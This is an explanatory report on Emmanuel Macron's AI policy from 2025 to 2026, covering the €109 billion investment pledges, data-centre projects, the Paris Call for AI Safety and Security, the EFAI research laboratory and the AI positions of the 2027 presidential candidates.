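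The main public measures of that week were the €655 million and the AI assistant for public employees that the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had promised two days before Macron's visit. The assistant matters more for European preference than its cost suggests, because buying from European suppliers is the state's most direct way to favour them. The auditors found in 2025 that the state had hardly used its purchasing for this purpose. Its digital directorate preferred to build its own tools, some of which performed poorly. One exception was a conversational assistant that the higher education ministry and the universities' shared IT agency began developing with a large French AI company in June 2025.

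Macron cannot impose a European preference by himself because EU law governs most large public contracts. He has continued to pursue sovereignty at the European level. On 2 December 2026, the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) accompanied the launch of a public-private initiative for European AI research.

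## Investment pledges, safety agreements and European initiatives led by the president

The public money in Macron's VivaTech and Élysée announcements is small compared with the private money he announced in February 2025. On 9 February, the day before the Paris summit opened, he said investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. Macron (2025) repeated the figure the next day in the speech that closed the summit's first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, and described it as foreign and French private investment in data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large French companies.

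The main pledges were:

- €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, for a very large data-centre campus;
- €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager;
- €3 billion from Iliad, a French telecoms group.

These three pledges add up to between €53 billion and €73 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the total. The Emirati range is €20 billion wide, so the seemingly exact total of €109 billion must include a guess about where in that range the investment will end up. The Emirati money is also only loosely "private", since the investor, MGX, is a fund backed by the state of Abu Dhabi.

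### What Macron offered investors

Macron's main offer to investors was electricity, which he promoted with the phrase "plug, baby, plug", a response to Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill". He told them that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, had low-carbon nuclear power available at all hours, and could supply new data centres as well as meet its own needs.

The offer was credible. A campus that drew 1.4 gigawatts all year would use about 12 terawatt-hours, so the exports would cover roughly seven such campuses. But annual exports do not guarantee supply on a cold winter evening, and a site also needs a high-voltage connection, which can take years to build. Macron also overstated nuclear power's share of French electricity, putting it at more than 75 percent when it was about two-thirds in 2024.

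He also offered 35 sites that the state had identified with local authorities, and promised faster procedures modelled on the restoration of Notre-Dame, the Paris cathedral that reopened in December 2024, five years after a fire. Macron summarised the method as setting a timeline, streamlining the procedures and putting somebody in charge. It is harder to apply to data centres because Notre-Dame was a single building with its own law and a dedicated public body, while the data centres belong to many investors and need permits in many places.

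In the same speech he urged European companies to buy European technology, and praised agreements between the French AI company Mistral and large French groups. This is in tension with the investment pledges, which came largely from abroad. *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, an article in the left-wing magazine Regards, argues that hosting other people's AI does not give a country control of its own. Data centres in France do bring tax revenue, construction work and computing capacity that French companies can rent. Whether they make France less reliant on other countries depends on who owns them, whose chips they use and who gets the computing time.

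### The comparison with Stargate

Macron said the total was "at the right scale" next to recent American announcements, and "exactly the same" when comparing the two countries as markets. The obvious comparison was Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, which Trump had presented at the White House in January. The table uses 2024 population and economic output figures and the exchange rate of the time.

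| | €109 billion in France | Stargate in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in dollars | $112 billion | $500 billion |
| Per inhabitant | about $1,640 | about $1,470 |
| Share of one year's economic output | about 3.6% | about 1.7% |

The French total was slightly larger than Stargate relative to population, so the claim holds. It was about twice as large relative to economic output, which is the more natural measure of a market, so Macron could have claimed more.

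Macron's comparison with Stargate holds for the two announcements, but it does not show that France was investing in AI at the American rate. Stargate was one venture, while the €109 billion combined pledges from many investors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together planned to spend more than $300 billion worldwide in 2025 alone, mostly on data centres. Stargate's investment was also planned over four years, whereas Macron said only that the French money was for "the years to come".

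### What had been built by late 2026

The best-known project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. MGX, Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and the public investment bank Bpifrance presented the plan in May 2025. They intended to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the campus in 2028. Even on schedule, the campus would have provided no computing capacity by December 2026, and most of the Emirati money would still have been unspent.

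Brookfield gave itself until 2030, so it is too early to say whether it will keep its promise. Iliad already ran data centres and a cloud business, so an outsider would struggle to separate its promised €3 billion from its normal spending.

Sesterce, a smaller company from Marseille, also made progress on an AI data centre at Alixan, in south-eastern France. A photograph accompanying Haeck (2026), *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, shows the announcement of the building permit on 17 July 2026. The permit came seventeen months after Macron promised to speed up procedures. It allows building to start, but it does not prove that the startup has the money, chips or customers.

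It is unclear how much of the €109 billion investors had contracted, spent or dropped by late 2026. A useful total would have to separate signed financing from land reservations and permits from construction, and exclude spending that companies had planned before the summit. Macron spoke of investments "confirmed" at the summit, which suggests that some were already under discussion.

Macron also called the summit a wake-up call for Europe. The European Commission has since begun to support large computing sites, and on 30 July 2026 it opened a process to fund seven hubs for training AI models. Haeck names Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain, but not France, as backers of plans for the largest hubs, although the process had only just begun.

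### Macron's position on AI rules

Macron's doubts about regulation predate the summit. In 2023, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI, and the hardest question was whether to put binding duties on makers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. In Toulouse on 11 December, a few days after negotiators agreed on binding rules, Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He noted that Britain would have no such rules for general-purpose models. France nevertheless approved the law in February 2024.

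In his summit speech, Macron asked for simpler rules and faster authorisations, and said Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". He promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children, but did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. This may be partly because he was speaking to investors and left regulation to a meeting with heads of state the next day. About sixty countries signed the resulting declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

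Macron's tone had changed by November 2026. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), he brought together about fifty heads of government, company leaders and researchers on 9 November, at the Élysée and by video, and wrote afterwards that AI posed real risks to "our collective security". The participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

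Macron's view of the danger seems to have changed more than his view of regulation. The Call is a voluntary agreement between governments and companies, much like the codes of conduct France preferred in 2023. It also calls for a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework, wording that a company worried about regulation could readily accept.

### Who signed the Paris Call, and what they promised

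The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Sakana AI). The list was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI without explanation.

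Britain's signature is a diplomatic gain for Macron, since the country had refused to sign the declaration of February 2025. The main non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta. Stanciuc quotes Macron as saying he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent evaluation, shared alerts and the responsibility of developers. That was an overstatement, because the United States did not sign even though Bessent had taken part.

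The strength of the promises varies a good deal from one subject to another.

| Subject | Who has to act | What the text asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | Install mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use |
| Outside testing | Developers | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Test results | All signatories | Publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a public repository |
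| Serious incidents | Governments and companies | Commit to sharing information, and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure and confidential channels without fear of retaliation |
| Liability | Governments | Recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete. It includes models that a company uses only internally, which customers and regulators rarely see. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, and developers cannot control copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral and Hugging Face both distribute such models. For these, the signatories only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

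The Call's strongest wording is the signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life. In practice, this depends on national authorities setting or recognising such standards. The Call sets no deadlines and provides no budget, no secretariat and no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version does not. Verification means checking whether signatories do what they promised, and none of the versions sets up a way to do it.

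CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. Its main gap is that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which a developer would have to stop. Other safety organisations still supported it. The Canadian list of backers includes LawZero, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI, another French group; AI Safety Connect; and the foreign-policy institute Ifri.

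CeSIA's criticism is right about the text, since a company could sign, decide for itself when outside testing was appropriate, and change very little. The best argument for the Call is that it gives governments, employees and journalists a public promise to hold companies to, and that a demand for binding limits would probably have driven some signatories away. Its value therefore depends on the follow-up. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when Macron will be out of office for most of the year.

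### The defence council, the expert report and EFAI

Macron took or sponsored three other steps that autumn, with very different practical effects.

On 14 October Macron chaired a defence council on AI. He has more direct authority over defence than over civilian policy. The council's discussions are secret, so outsiders can judge only the decisions the government publishes. The ministries concerned would have to carry out any decision and pay for it from their own budgets.

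The expert report of 10 November, whose title translates as "Protect without preventing", examined the risks of chatbots, AI companions and toys that contain AI. CIANum, the advisory council on AI, formed a group of nine experts under the AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. They held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

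Generative AI had 33 million users in France at the start of 2026, nearly half the country, while a quarter of the French expressed fears about its risks. The Élysée presents the report as continuing work that Macron began more than a year earlier on digital technology and democracy, so he can claim credit for putting the question on the agenda. The recommendations are not binding and come with no funding. Ministers, parliament or the European Union would have to adopt them, and Macron had about six months left in office.

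The third step was the launch on 2 December of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) to create a research laboratory. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding countries working with the European Commission: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The governments provide public computing capacity and private partners provide money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports initial private commitments of €800 million over five years for a non-profit laboratory.

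That is an average of €160 million a year, before counting the value of the computing time. It is a large budget for a research institute, but less than 1 percent of the €109 billion announced at the Paris summit. Like that sum, the commitments to EFAI are pledges, and it is uncertain how much money will arrive. EFAI has an advantage over the Paris Call in that it has a specific task and its founders control the public computers it needs. Macron hosted the launch, but the credit belongs to seven governments, and the laboratory will need their support after he leaves office.

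### What the 2027 candidates would keep or change

Two days after the EFAI launch, five presidential candidates debated AI on the news channel BFMTV: Marine Le Pen of the far-right Rassemblement national, the centrists Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal, Bruno Retailleau of the conservative Républicains, and Raphaël Glucksmann of the centre-left. Philippe and Attal both served as prime minister under Macron, and Retailleau is a former interior minister.

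All five presidential candidates want France to adopt "sovereign" AI, according to Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*. Sovereignty, Macron's main theme since 2025, is therefore likely to outlast his presidency, at least as a slogan. The candidates disagree about what it requires. Loupia reports that they are split over taxing AI and over European digital rules, and Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) describes their clash over how to achieve sovereignty and what role Europe should play.

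They have prepared to very different degrees. Retailleau devotes 56 pages of his programme to AI, and Philippe and Attal a chapter each, according to Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie…* (2026). The others had so far offered only occasional statements or a few measures. They include the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the conservative David Lisnard, who were both absent from the debate.

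The sharpest break with Macron's strategy concerns the civil service. His government promised public employees an AI assistant, while some candidates want to use AI to reduce their number. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that Retailleau would free up nearly 300,000 posts. He would move half of them to front-line work and eliminate the other half, between 2 and 3 percent of France's roughly 5.8 million public jobs, as people retire. Philippe wants to reduce staff "a little" and reorganise the courts. Le Pen says the ministries have too little AI, but would use it to make civil servants more productive, not to dismiss them. Glucksmann opposes job cuts and wants to use the time saved to improve contact with the public.

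Glucksmann also proposes extending the contributions that finance the welfare state to AI and robots, on the principle that whatever creates profit should help pay for solidarity. This would change the offer Macron made to investors in 2025, although the effect would depend on whether the charge fell on data centres, AI companies or every business that uses AI.

At an earlier debate, in Marseille in September, the parties disagreed more about regulation and planning. Regards reports that the Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, called for an international scientific body like the one for climate, much as Macron had in 2018. Faure also wanted regular summits to set common rules and an authority to assess risks. Manuel Bompard, of Mélenchon's party La France insoumise, criticised France for staying out of a United Nations working group on AI that already included about twenty countries. He wanted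 public investment, economic planning and research on technologies such as quantum computing.

Alexandre Loubet, of the Rassemblement national, would have France specialise in fields where it is already strong, such as robotics. Sarah Knafo, of the far-right party Reconquête, saw a chance to cut 800,000 public jobs, more than five times Retailleau's figure.
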